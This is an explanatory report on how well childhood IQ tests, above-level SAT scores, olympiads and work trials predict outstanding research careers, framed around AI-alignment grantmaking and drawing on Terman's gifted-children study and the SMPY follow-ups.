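# Predicting exceptional research ability from olympiads, early tests and work trials

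## How predictions of research ability are judged

Universities, employers and grantmakers try to predict who will do outstanding research from childhood test scores, competition medals, university records and sometimes a short exercise or a few months of paid work. A funder of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has the same problem. It can support only a limited number of people and wants to find the few whose research will matter most.

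The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Funders often run short of staff time to judge applicants before they run short of money. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make such grants, and a single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. A marker that grantmakers could read off a CV would be very useful if it predicted research ability.

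Research output is very unequal. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that over three decades the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's publications, and the top 10% produced about half. If alignment research is similar, a funder that misses a handful of the most productive researchers loses a large part of what its money could have bought, no matter how good its average grantee is.

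Those figures describe past output. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), an informal review of the evidence, uses a lottery to show that unequal results may not be predictable. The winnings are very unequal, even though every ticket had the same chance before the draw. If luck makes most of the difference between researchers, no test will find the top 1% beforehand. The review's guess is that future output is still very unequal in some fields, including science, but less so than past output suggests.

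### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a funder gives 200 applicants a two-hour exercise, marks it out of 100, funds all of them regardless of score, and looks at their work five years later. The exercise score, such as 71, is the **predictor**, which the funder knows when it makes its funding decisions. The later outcome, such as four published papers, is the **criterion** against which the funder judges the predictor.

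**Validity** is the correlation between a predictor and the criterion, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. On a bell curve, applicants who score two standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average on the exercise do better than about 98 people in 100. If the exercise has a validity of 0.5, these applicants will on average be one standard deviation above the average on the criterion, better than about 84 in 100. With a validity of 0.2, they will on average be 0.4 of a standard deviation above it, better than about 66 in 100.

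A correlation summarizes the whole range of people, but the funder cares mostly about the top, so other measures divide people into successes and the rest. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants produce something that other researchers build on. The **base rate** is then 10%, which is the success rate a funder choosing at random would get on average. Suppose also that the funder had backed only the 40 highest scorers, and that 10 of them were among the 20 successes. The **hit rate**, the share of grants that went to people who succeeded, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. **Coverage**, the share of successes that the funder backed, is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

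In the example, the **AUC** ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant from the 20 successes scored higher than a randomly chosen one from the other 180. It does not depend on where the funder draws the line. A coin toss gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The example implies an AUC of about 0.75, which means that the success scored higher in about three out of four such pairs.

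Hardly any funder backs every applicant, and a correlation shrinks when researchers can study only people who already scored high. This effect is called **range restriction**. If the exercise has a validity of 0.50 among all applicants and the funder backs the top tenth, the correlation among the people it backs will be only about 0.23, assuming scores and outcomes follow bell curves. The exercise is as good as before, but the people being compared have similar scores.

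During the Second World War, the US Army let 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores, an experiment most selectors cannot run (Carretta and Ree, *Correction for Range Restriction*, 2021). Among the men who would have met the normal standard, some of the tests had no statistically significant relation to success in training, and one had a negative correlation with it. But among all 1,036, every test predicted success. Statisticians have formulas for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those selected, though *Predictive validities* (2009) objects that corrected figures (0.50 in place of 0.25, in one case) can make a test look better than it is.

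### Ten stars in ten thousand people

Exceptional researchers are far rarer than one in ten, so most of the people a test flags can turn out not to be exceptional. Suppose that 10 people in a pool of 10,000 will become exceptional researchers, and that a test flags the 100 highest scorers, three of whom do.

| | Future stars | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 9,893 | 9,900 |
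| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 0.1% and the hit rate is 3%, so flagged people are thirty times as likely as average to become stars. But 97 of the 100 flagged people never become stars, and the funder turned away seven of the ten people who do. The same results can therefore be used to sell the test, by citing the thirtyfold increase, or to argue for abolishing it, by citing the seven missed stars.

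Which description matters depends on the funder's goal. A funder with 100 grants to give can expect to pick three stars if it uses the test, whereas a lottery would pick none nine times out of ten. If one star is worth more than a hundred ordinary grantees, the test is well worth using. But a funder that wanted to support most of the field's future leaders would still fail.

A better test could raise the hit rate to at most 10%, because there are 100 grants and only 10 stars. The test in the table is already fairly strong. If the scores of stars and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, its results correspond to an AUC of about 0.90. Moving the cutoff raises either coverage or the hit rate but lowers the other. With the same test, the top 10 scorers would include about one star, which gives a hit rate of 10% and coverage of 10%. The top 1,000 would include about seven, which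 gives a hit rate of 0.7% and coverage of 70%.

Many markers are only a yes or no, such as whether someone has a medal. If we keep only the flag from the invented test and discard the scores behind it, the AUC drops to about 0.65, because the flag no longer ranks the 9,900 people without one. The correlation between being flagged and being a star is 0.09, and anyone who saw only this number might well discard a marker that raises the odds thirtyfold. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the test classifies 9,896 people correctly, while flagging nobody would classify 9,990 correctly.

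Published studies often supply only half of such a table. Studies that start with eminent people and look back at their youth can measure coverage, while studies that follow a tested group forward can measure the hit rate. Kwiek and Roszka cite a study of 100 prominent researchers in which coverage was 95%: that share had at least one of four distinctions in the first five years of their careers, namely a post at a top-25 university, a paper in a top-five journal, a majority of papers in high-impact journals, or a prominent co-author. But a great many researchers who are now forgotten also had at least one of these distinctions, and the hit rate can't be calculated without counting them.

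The opposite slip is to conclude from a few successful people with poor scores that the scores are worthless. Critics of the GRE, the test that many American graduate schools have used for admission, have argued this way. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, answered them with a simulation. Two independent traits, labelled test score and research experience, each explained a quarter of the variation in simulated students' performance, and chance explained the remaining half. Test scores plainly mattered in that world, because Small had built it so, and yet low scorers with enough experience still did well. (Among the students admitted, the two traits were negatively correlated although they were unrelated in the full pool, an artefact that statisticians call collider bias.)

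### What counts as success

Every figure so far depends on the choice of criterion. Work psychologists have long called this the criterion problem, and *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) describes it as still unresolved. A measure can leave out some of what matters and also pick up things that are irrelevant.

Citations show that other researchers have used a piece of work, but as Kwiek and Roszka point out, they also follow the author's reputation and the journal's prestige. They may also exaggerate differences between researchers. The top tenth of Polish scientists wrote about half the publications, whereas *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026) reports that the top tenth of a university's scientists receive about 65% of its citations, and the bottom half about 3%. The two samples are different, so the comparison is loose. Still, 80,000 Hours gives a reason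 to expect such a gap. If everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations, citations will be more unequal than the ability behind them.

Prizes come closer to measuring what a funder of exceptional people is looking for, because specialists award them for work they think is important. But a committee may take decades to recognise a result, and because it has few awards to give, it will pass over people whose work was just as good. With so few winners, one person can also change the statistics a lot. In the invented table, flagging one more star would raise coverage from 30% to 40%.

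Supervisors can rate a researcher after a few months, and their ratings can reflect things that never reach a publication list, such as care in checking results or help given to colleagues. But ratings are weak at distinguishing among the best researchers. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the leading journals of 54 fields, and in every field a curve with a long upper tail fitted the counts far better than a bell curve. They deliberately left supervisors' ratings out of their data. Organisations often tell raters to follow a bell curve, or adjust the ratings afterwards to fit one. A very good researcher and one who produces ten times as much may then both get the top mark, so a predictor could agree well with the ratings without helping a funder tell the two apart.

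The three criteria can rank the same people differently. A researcher who is hard to manage, publishes little and has one great idea would get poor ratings but might do very well on prizes. A test that selects for conscientious colleagues might look excellent when judged in the first year but useless when judged after thirty years. Alignment research is a young field, and it is unclear how far it has any criterion that a funder could use.

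### Predicting success and causing it

A marker can predict success because it reflects ability or because it brings opportunities. A medal at eighteen may help a student get into a famous university, where a well-known supervisor takes an interest, suggests a good problem and later writes the letter that secures a job. Medallists have better careers than other people twenty years later, but the correlation doesn't show whether the medal reflected their ability or helped them advance.

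Sociologists of science have good reason to suspect that early recognition itself contributes to later success. In 1968 Robert Merton described what became known as the Matthew effect, in which scientists who already have recognition receive more of it than others do for comparable work. *Success in Science* (2026) accordingly treats publications, grants and academy memberships as signals of a scientist's place in a hierarchy, which institutions reproduce by selecting people on those signals. Allison and Stewart, whose 1974 study Kwiek and Roszka discuss, found that accumulated advantage explains part of the inequality among scientists, but it cannot explain differences among the youngest, who have not had time to accumulate any. Ability and accumulated advantage probably both shape most careers, but a correlation alone cannot show how much each contributes.

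One way to separate the effect of a medal from that of ability is to compare contestants who scored a point above the medal cutoff with those who scored a point below it. The two groups have nearly the same ability, so if their later careers differ, the medal itself had an effect.

A funder that only wants to back future stars doesn't need to know why a marker such as an olympiad medal predicts success, as long as medallists keep getting the same opportunities. The reason matters when the funder asks what its grant will change. If medals predict success mainly because they bring opportunities, a grant may do more for an able person without a medal than for a medallist who already has several offers. Selectors may also be partly responsible for the marker's record. When universities and funders all favour medallists, their support will help medallists do well, and medals will predict success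 in later studies.

Researchers have studied markers of research ability from childhood through working life. The earliest are intelligence tests in primary school, which Lewis Terman used to identify gifted Californian children in the 1920s. Later markers include college entrance tests taken at about thirteen, olympiad medals from the last years of secondary school, and the grades, test scores and early papers of doctoral students in their twenties. The markers from working life, which have no fixed age, are short exercises that copy part of a job, fellowship application data, and trials in which a candidate does real work for days or months before getting a lasting offer. Later markers tend to be closer to research itself and more expensive to obtain. A list of medallists is free, while a trial can require months of salary and a mentor's time, and a funder can use it to assess only people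 who have already passed all the earlier filters.

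## Terman's gifted children and the Nobel laureates he missed

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began looking for at least a thousand of California's brightest schoolchildren to follow into adulthood. Five years earlier he had published the Stanford-Binet, an American version of a French intelligence test, scaled so that the average child has an IQ of 100. He wanted to know what very bright children were like and what became of them, at a time when many people believed they were sickly and would burn out early. He named the project Genetic Studies of Genius, and critics have judged it ever since by whether it found any geniuses.

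### How Terman chose the children

Terman could not test every pupil in the state, so he relied on teachers to narrow the field. Terman and Oden (1947) describe the procedure in *The Gifted Child Grows Up*. Each teacher in grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest child from the previous year's class. These children took a group test. Those who did well sat a short version of the Stanford-Binet alone with an examiner, and those who did well on that sat the full version. The cut-off was an IQ of 140, though Terman let in 62 children who scored between 135 and 139. Most of these were siblings of children already in the study, or older pupils for whom the test had too few hard questions. Terman and Oden call the cut-off arbitrary and say they never assumed that everyone above it was a potential genius.

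This search found 661 children among about 160,000 pupils, or roughly four in a thousand. Terman then added children whom volunteers had tested elsewhere, high-school students with very high scores on group tests, and some younger siblings. By 1928 he had 1,528 subjects, 857 of them male and 671 female.

Terman's assistants tested every pupil in three schools to find out how many children the teachers had overlooked. The nominations had led them to nearly 90% of the children who could have qualified. Terman and Oden suspected that the rest did less well in class or spoke up less. The most productive nomination was the youngest child in the class, slightly ahead of the child the teacher thought brightest. Teachers tended to judge pupils by the quality of their work and forget their age.

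### What became of them

Two-thirds of the group earned bachelor's degrees, ten times the national rate for their generation, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000). The group included 97 PhDs, 57 medical doctors and 92 lawyers. In 1954 the group's white-collar men had a median income of $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally.

Their research record was also far above average. Terman reported in 1954 that the roughly 800 men in the study, then in their early forties, had published more than 1,400 scientific, technical and professional articles and held more than 150 patents. He estimated that most such achievements were 10 to 30 times as common in the group as among 800 men picked at random. The study's members included Ancel Keys, who linked cholesterol to heart disease, and Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear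 weapons laboratory. But no member won a Nobel or a Pulitzer Prize, and some worked as policemen, typists and filing clerks.

Comparing these children with the general population makes the test look better than it was, because they had other advantages. About four in five of their fathers worked in business or the professions, and a third had finished college. The average parent had four or five more years of schooling than other Americans of the same generation. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin objected that children picked at random from similar homes would have done about as well. Terman had no such comparison group, so his data cannot show whether Sorokin was right.

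Terman also interfered in his subjects' lives. Stanford Magazine reports that he wrote letters of recommendation mentioning the study and helped several subjects get into Stanford and other universities. A quarter of the men and almost a third of the women later said that being in the study had changed their lives. Some of the study's apparent success at prediction may therefore be an effect of having been selected.

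### The most and least successful men

Comparing members of the group with one another avoids some of these problems. Terman and Oden had three judges rate 730 men who were at least 25 in 1940 on how far each had used his ability, with little weight on income. They then compared the 150 highest-rated men with the 150 lowest-rated.

As boys, the successful men had scored only slightly higher on intelligence tests than the others. The two groups had done about equally well in elementary school, but the successful men did better in high school. About nine in ten of the successful men finished college, compared with fewer than four in ten of the others. The successful men's fathers were also much more likely to have degrees.

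The other large difference was in drive. In 1922 parents and teachers had rated each boy on 25 traits, and the boys who later succeeded had got higher ratings for perseverance, self-confidence and the desire to excel. By 1940 the gap in such traits had grown, but by then the raters knew how the men's careers had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. The 1922 ratings are better evidence because the raters could not have known who would succeed.

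Terman and Oden concluded that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated". That is true of these men, but Terman had chosen them all for very high IQs and not for perseverance. This range restriction makes IQ look less important than it would among boys in general.

Suppose that childhood IQ correlates at 0.5 with adult success among all boys. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation among boys above 140 will be only about 0.17. The real scores had a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the correlation probably fell less, perhaps to 0.36. Selecting boys by IQ would have left most of the variation in drive, and so most of drive's correlation with success.

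The test itself was also weak at this level. Lubinski and Benbow (2020) argue that a study can detect differences within the top 1% only if its tests are hard enough to separate such people, and they also ask for large samples, decades of follow-up and outcomes rare enough to be demanding. Terman had the sample and the decades, but Terman and Oden admit that the Stanford-Binet ran out of hard questions for older children. (SMPY, a later study designed to improve on Terman's, gave bright thirteen-year-olds a college entrance test instead.)

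Among boys who had already passed a very high IQ cut-off, perseverance and family background separated the successful from the unsuccessful better than a few more IQ points did. The comparison is not evidence that a persevering boy of average IQ would have done as well.

### Shockley and Alvarez

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor. Luis Alvarez won the same prize in 1968 for work that included the hydrogen bubble chamber, a device for studying subatomic particles. Both were Californian schoolboys of about the right age for Terman's study, and according to Stanford Magazine, his team tested both but did not select either. Critics have used the story against intelligence tests since the early 1990s. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018) is a typical retelling.

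The evidence for this story has gaps. Shockley scored 129 at the age of eight or nine, which the essayist Gwern notes in *Genius Revisited Revisited* was about 11 points below the normal cut-off and 6 below the one for special cases. But Shockley was born in 1910, so he took that test in 1918 or 1919, before Terman's survey of the schools began in September 1921. Terman was already following about a hundred children who had scored above 130, so Shockley could have entered the study through an early test, but 129 would have just missed that standard too. For the survey itself to have turned him down, as the usual version has it, he must have taken a second test in 1921 or 1922.

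Nautilus reports that Alvarez took Terman's test at about ten, which fits the dates of the study, and scored too low. His actual score is missing. Some retellings put Alvarez and Shockley both in the mid-130s, which contradicts Shockley's score of 129. Without Alvarez's score, nobody can tell how far he fell below the cutoff or whether he reached the individual test.

One explanation for the low scores is that the Stanford-Binet measured the wrong abilities. *Recognizing Spatial Intelligence* suggests that it largely neglected spatial ability, the capacity to picture and manipulate shapes, which is plausibly useful for designing physical devices. Another explanation is that children's scores are unstable. One boy in Terman's study had an IQ of 140 at five and 162 at eleven. If a score can move by 22 points, a child who falls 11 points short of the cutoff might well have qualified in another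 year. Two cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and both may be right.

### How likely any such study was to find a laureate

In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's search with 168,000 candidates, two of whom were future laureates. The model allowed for error in the IQ scores and for a link between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. In the simulations, Terman was unlikely to select a future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and the cut-off was so high.

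Some rough arithmetic, separate from their model, shows how much rarity matters. Two laureates among 168,000 children is one in 84,000, so 1,528 children chosen at random would include about 0.02 laureates on average. If Terman's children were 20 times as likely as others to win, the expected number would still be only 0.36, and a group of that size would contain no laureate about 70% of the time. If they were 50 times as likely, it would contain none about 40% of the time. The lack of a Nobel Prize in the group is therefore compatible with both a useless test and a very powerful one.

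When the expected number is that small, a single early death can also matter. By 1940, 61 members of the group had died. One was a physicist who earned his PhD at 22 and was listed in *American Men of Science*, a directory of leading researchers, at 29. He contracted tuberculosis a year later and died at 35.

Gwern makes the same argument about Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which admitted very young children with an average IQ of 157. A survey of 210 former pupils from the 1940s to 1960 found that over 80% had at least a master's degree, but none was a laureate. The researchers were disappointed. Gwern replies that the United States has perhaps one science laureate per million people. He also expects children who average 157 at four or five to average closer to 133 as adults, because scores at that age predict adult IQ only loosely and an extreme score is usually partly luck.

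The same drift affects who reaches the cut-off. If the correlation between IQ at about ten and adult IQ is 0.75, a future laureate with an adult IQ of 145 would have scored about 134 on average as a child, with a 28% chance of reaching 140. Since the teachers' nominations led Terman to only about 90% of the children who could qualify, the chance of getting into the study falls to 25%. He would then have had a 56% chance of missing both of two such children, or 83% if their adult IQs were 135.

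To include Shockley, Terman would have had to lower his cutoff from 140 to 129 and follow almost six times as many people, in a project that had already cost close to $150,000 by 1947. On a bell curve, about 1,000 children in 168,000 score 140 or more, and nearly 5,900 score 129 or more. Warne and colleagues also conclude that the changes needed to include one or both laureates were impractical.

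The two misses count against the claim that a high cut-off on childhood IQ takes in nearly all future laureates. If Terman's procedure caught 80% of future laureates, it would miss both boys only 4% of the time. If it caught 50%, it would miss both a quarter of the time, so the two misses would not be surprising. This calculation assumes that Terman screened both boys, which is uncertain for Shockley. The evidence is weaker still if critics picked out these two laureates because they were missed.

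Warne and colleagues think that predicting eminence would require several measures of ability and other traits, but their simulation did not test such a combination. Terman's comparison of his most and least successful men suggests that perseverance would be sensible to include. However, success for these men meant a good career, so the comparison cannot show what separates a good scientist from a laureate.

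## Mathematically precocious thirteen-year-olds followed to middle age

The psychologist Julian Stanley, of Johns Hopkins University, suspected that Terman would have found Shockley and Alvarez if he had used a good test of mathematical reasoning. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) traces Stanley's search for such a test to 1968, when he met Joseph Bates, a 12-year-old who was so far ahead of the adults on a university computing course that he was teaching graduate students to program. Stanley gave Bates the SAT, the college entrance exam that Americans usually take between 16 and 18. Bates scored well above what Johns Hopkins required for admission and enrolled there at 13.

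In March 1972 Stanley gave the mathematics part of the SAT to 450 bright 12- to 14-year-olds from the Baltimore area. Many solved kinds of problems they had never met in class, and a surprising number beat the admission cut-offs of elite universities. This work grew into the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which now covers more than 5,000 people. Its present directors, Lubinski and Benbow, write in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that a mathematics test would "undoubtedly" have identified Shockley and Alvarez, but this is a guess, since neither boy has such a score on record.

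### A hard test for young children

Ordinary school tests have few questions that a very bright 12-year-old can't answer, so the best pupils' scores bunch together near the maximum and the tests can't rank them well. Above-level testing avoids this by giving children a test for older students. American talent searches invite children who score in the top 3% on a school achievement test to take the SAT. Lubinski and Benbow report that these children's scores are spread out in the same way as those of high-school students.

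Each part of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800. When SMPY chose its members, a child under 13 who scored 390 in mathematics or 370 in verbal reasoning ranked in about the top 1 in 100. A score of 500 in mathematics or 430 in verbal reasoning meant the top 1 in 200, and 700 or 630 meant the top 1 in 10,000. Few of the children had studied algebra, so most had to reason through questions that older students can answer partly from their lessons.

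By high school, the stage the SAT was designed for, the more and the less able members of SMPY's top 1% all scored close to the maximum, so the exam could no longer distinguish between them. A funder who sees a high-school SAT score on an adult's CV therefore learns much less than SMPY learned from the same exam at 12.

SMPY has followed four groups of children, as well as a separate group of graduate students.

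| Cut-off | Years tested | Children | Mostly from | Answered at about 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1972–74 | 2,188 | Maryland | 1,159 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1976–79 | 778 | Mid-Atlantic states | 491 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1980–83 | 501 | Whole United States | 334 |
| Top 3 in 100 | 1992–97 | 1,130 | Midwest | Not yet 50 |

More than 80% of the top 1-in-10,000 group answered a survey in their early thirties. At about 50, roughly half to two-thirds of each group responded. People with successful careers may be more willing to reply, so the success rates at 50 are probably somewhat too high. In an interview with Vanderbilt University, where the study is now based, Lubinski said that members had become easy to find online and that Google's databases of patents and papers had replaced some of the survey questions. This improves accuracy, but people with public careers are also the easiest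 to find.

### The top 1% at fifty

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) surveyed 1,037 men and 613 women from the two older groups. Of these 1,650 people, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at large or well-known companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, obtained 681 patents and received $358 million in grants. Grants pay for research, so the grant total is weak evidence of what the research achieved.

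The totals come to only 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents for each of the 1,650 people, and about three-quarters of the group had no refereed publication. The tenure rate, about one person in 24, is a more useful hit rate for a funder looking for researchers.

That is still far above the rate for Americans in general. But SMPY has the same weakness that Sorokin saw in Terman's study, because it has no comparison group of equally able children who never took the test. Clynes reports that programmes for gifted children have mostly reached able pupils from well-off families.

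The hit rate also depends on the period. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compares three American studies of children in about the top 1%. In Terman's study, which began in the 1920s, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. In Project Talent, which began in 1960, the figures were 30% and 5%. In SMPY's two older groups, they were 28% and 24%. The rise among women presumably came from wider opportunities rather than greater ability, and a test score can't predict those opportunities.

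### The top 1 in 10,000

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 members of the most selective group for ten years and found them pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the general rate. Lubinski and colleagues found that 52% of the 380 members who replied had a doctorate in research, medicine or law by an average age of about 34. More than half of those doctorates came from American universities ranked in the top ten. Members of the group also held tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities about as often as former doctoral students from leading science departments, although SMPY had chosen them by a single exam score before they were 13.

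In the next follow-up, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) studied 320 people at age 38. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* (2014) reports that 44% of them had doctorates and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Together they had published 392 refereed articles in science and technology and received more than $25 million in grants.

These results were very unequal. Seven people had received nearly $20 million of the grant money, including one who had received $9 million. Three people had each made 100 software contributions, together almost 44% of the group's total. Everyone in the group had passed the same extreme cut-off, so a funder could not have used it to predict which seven would attract most of the money.

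SMPY surveyed the group again in 2017 and 2018, when its members were about 50. Of the 334 who replied, 53% had a doctorate, 45% had a refereed publication and 10.8% had tenure at a research university. Even if none of those who didn't reply had tenure, the rate for the whole group would be about 7%.

The three surveys are not fully consistent. The share with a doctorate fell from 52% at age 34 to 44% at 38, then rose to 53% at 50, even though people keep their doctorates. Some of the difference may come from who replied, but the count at 38 probably missed some achievements. It also recorded refereed publications for only 24% of the group, about half the share at 50, although most researchers first publish well before 38.

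No newer follow-up of careers has appeared. Lubinski's publication list (2026) has two papers from 2025, one on what SMPY's members think of their schooling and one on fairness in selection. Two more are in preparation, about the members' contributions to their communities and how parenthood affects their incomes.

The best check on these figures comes from another talent search, at Duke University. Makel and colleagues (2016) traced 259 people from it who had also scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) compares them with SMPY's 320 members at age 38.

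| Outcome | Duke | SMPY |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |
| At least one refereed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one grant from the National Science Foundation | 4% | 6% |

The Duke group did a little worse on most measures but still far outperformed the general population. In groups of this size, the gap in tenure could easily be due to chance. The gap in publications is much too large to be chance, and it adds to the suspicion that the count of SMPY's publications at 38 was incomplete. The Duke sample was separate from SMPY's, but the research teams overlapped, because Lubinski, Benbow and Kell also co-wrote the Duke paper. They and their students have produced nearly all the analyses of SMPY.

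### Whether more ability keeps paying off

In 2005, 79 academics and university administrators signed a letter to *Science* about standardized tests. They wrote that there was little evidence that people with the very highest scores had more successful scientific careers, because too many other factors were involved. Many psychologists have similarly held that ability stops mattering above some threshold, which Clynes says is often put at an IQ of 120.

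SMPY can test this because its exam separates people within the top 1%. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) divided 1,975 members of the two older groups into quarters by their mathematics scores at about age 12. The bottom quarter averaged 455 and the top quarter 620. Lubinski and colleagues report that twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at top-50 universities than the bottom quarter. Lubinski and Benbow found the same pattern when they ranked more than 2,300 members by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. Even the bottom quarter did much better than the general population.

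Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) studied the members who had reached the top of academic science. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that 18 of them had tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 American universities. Their mathematics scores at 13 averaged 697, and the lowest was 580. All 18 therefore scored far above the average of the bottom quarter in the 2005 study, but a cut-off of 700 would have excluded at least one of them and perhaps many.

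In 2008, Park and colleagues found that higher scorers still produced more after allowing for people's level of education and the standing of their university. This suggests that getting into better universities doesn't fully explain their advantage. These adjustments would introduce collider bias that makes the effect of ability look smaller than it is, because a person with a relatively low score who still earned a doctorate from a leading university probably had unusual drive or luck.

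When surveyed at 50, 3.4% of the top 1-in-100 group had earned tenure at a research university, compared with 5.1% of the top 1-in-200 group and 10.8% of the top 1-in-10,000 group. At the 25 highest-ranked universities, the figures were 1.5%, 2.2% and 6.0%. The most selective group had a larger share of men, but this does not explain the rise, because among men alone the figures for research universities were 4.7%, 6.4% and 10.3%. The groups grew up in different years and places, which could account for some of the gap. Wai and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing children within the same group.

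The letter to *Science* was therefore wrong about the top scorers, at least on average, but right that other things matter a great deal, since about nine in ten of the most selective group did not have tenure at a research university. SMPY also provides little evidence about differences among children above the 1 in 10,000 level, because some of them got close to the maximum score at 12.

A harder objection is that SMPY improved its members' prospects. Stanley wanted to help the children as well as study them, and he and his colleagues arranged early university places and summer courses. According to Lubinski and Benbow, children who scored 500 could learn a year of a high-school subject in three weeks, and those who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much. Clynes reports that members who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able members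 who didn't, and more than twice as likely to earn a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Nobody assigned children to skip grades at random, and the most driven children may have been the most likely to skip. But if skipping grades had even part of the effect these figures suggest, it also makes the test look more predictive than it is. Grade-skipping was common in the top 1-in-10,000 group, so the highest scorers had more help as well as more ability. A selector who used the same exam without offering the same opportunities should expect a lower hit rate.

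It is less certain how far these findings hold outside the United States. According to Clynes, the Munich Longitudinal Study of Giftedness, which began following German students in the 1980s, also found that cognitive ability was the best predictor, while motivation, curiosity and the ability to cope with stress had only a limited influence. That supports the general finding, but not the specific rates of tenure and patents, which depend on American universities and companies.

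### Kinds of ability, and interests

Not everyone with a high score goes into science. Lubinski and Benbow report that among men who had scored at least 700 in mathematics, 28% had a doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the physical sciences by about age 33. Others had gone into medicine, law or business. A funder that wants researchers in one field would count someone who became an outstanding surgeon as a miss.

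The balance between a child's mathematical and verbal abilities helps predict the kind of work they later produce. In both the SMPY and the Duke groups, people who were stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning tended to produce patents and scientific papers, while those with the opposite balance tended to produce books and work in the humanities. Nearly all of them had an estimated IQ of 160 or more, so a single IQ score would not have shown this difference.

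In the late 1970s, Stanley also tested the spatial ability of 563 of the top 1-in-200 group, using tests for high-school seniors. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a refereed publication or a patent. Kell and colleagues (2013) sorted these people into four categories: 65 had published in science and technology, 35 in biology or medicine, and 27 in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences, while 33 had only patents. Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation between the categories, and that adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Patent holders tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability. People who published in science and technology tended to be strong in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability.

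This analysis included only people who had already produced something, and it predicted what kind of thing they had produced. Clynes instead describes the result as a correlation with the number of patents and papers, which would make spatial ability a predictor of how much people produce. The analysis doesn't estimate how much a spatial test would improve a funder's chance of picking a productive person out of the 563.

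Lubinski and Benbow estimate that talent searches based on mathematical and verbal scores miss about half of the children in the top 1% for spatial ability. It is unclear whether such a search would have found Shockley or Alvarez.

Interests at 13 also help predict later careers. SMPY gave many of its members the Study of Values, a questionnaire on how much a person cares about theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious matters. Researchers combined the answers with SAT scores in a formula to predict what kind of degree each child would take. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) tested the same formula against the careers of 677 members at age 50. They judged that 12% had become eminent, and the formula distinguished those eminent in science and technology from those eminent in the humanities and social sciences or in other fields.

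Predictions made at age 13 rarely hold up after 35 years, and this one is more unusual because the researchers had fitted the formula to degrees, not careers. But this finding, too, is mainly about which field people enter. A funder could use interests to exclude children who were likely to become eminent lawyers, which would raise its hit rate for scientists, but it would still have to identify the 12% who become eminent.

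Some of what separates the eminent from the rest may be impossible to measure at 13. In their mid-thirties, the men in the top 1-in-10,000 group worked an average of 48 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 11. If their hours followed a bell curve, about one in six would have worked more than 59 hours and one in six fewer than 37. Lubinski and Benbow argue that willingness to work long hours is one of the main differences between outstanding careers and good ones.

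### How many future researchers the test would find

SMPY's figures are hit rates. Calculating coverage also requires the number of successful people who would have failed the test, which can be worked out from the base rate for two outcomes. About 2% of Americans have a doctorate in research, medicine or law, and about 1% have a patent. The table applies these rates, and SMPY's rates at age 50, to a hypothetical million children.

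| | Doctorate | Patent | Tenure at a research university | Tenure at a top-25 university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 children | 20,000 | 10,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| The top 10,000 (1 in 100) | 3,000 | 540 | 340 | 150 |
| The top 100 (1 in 10,000) | 53 | 16 | 11 | 6 |

Selecting the top 1 in 100 would include about 15% of the people who later earn doctorates and 5% of those who later earn patents. Selecting only the top 1 in 10,000 would include about 0.3% and 0.2% of these groups, respectively. Most people who earn a doctorate or a patent would not have scored in the top 1% on this exam at age 12.

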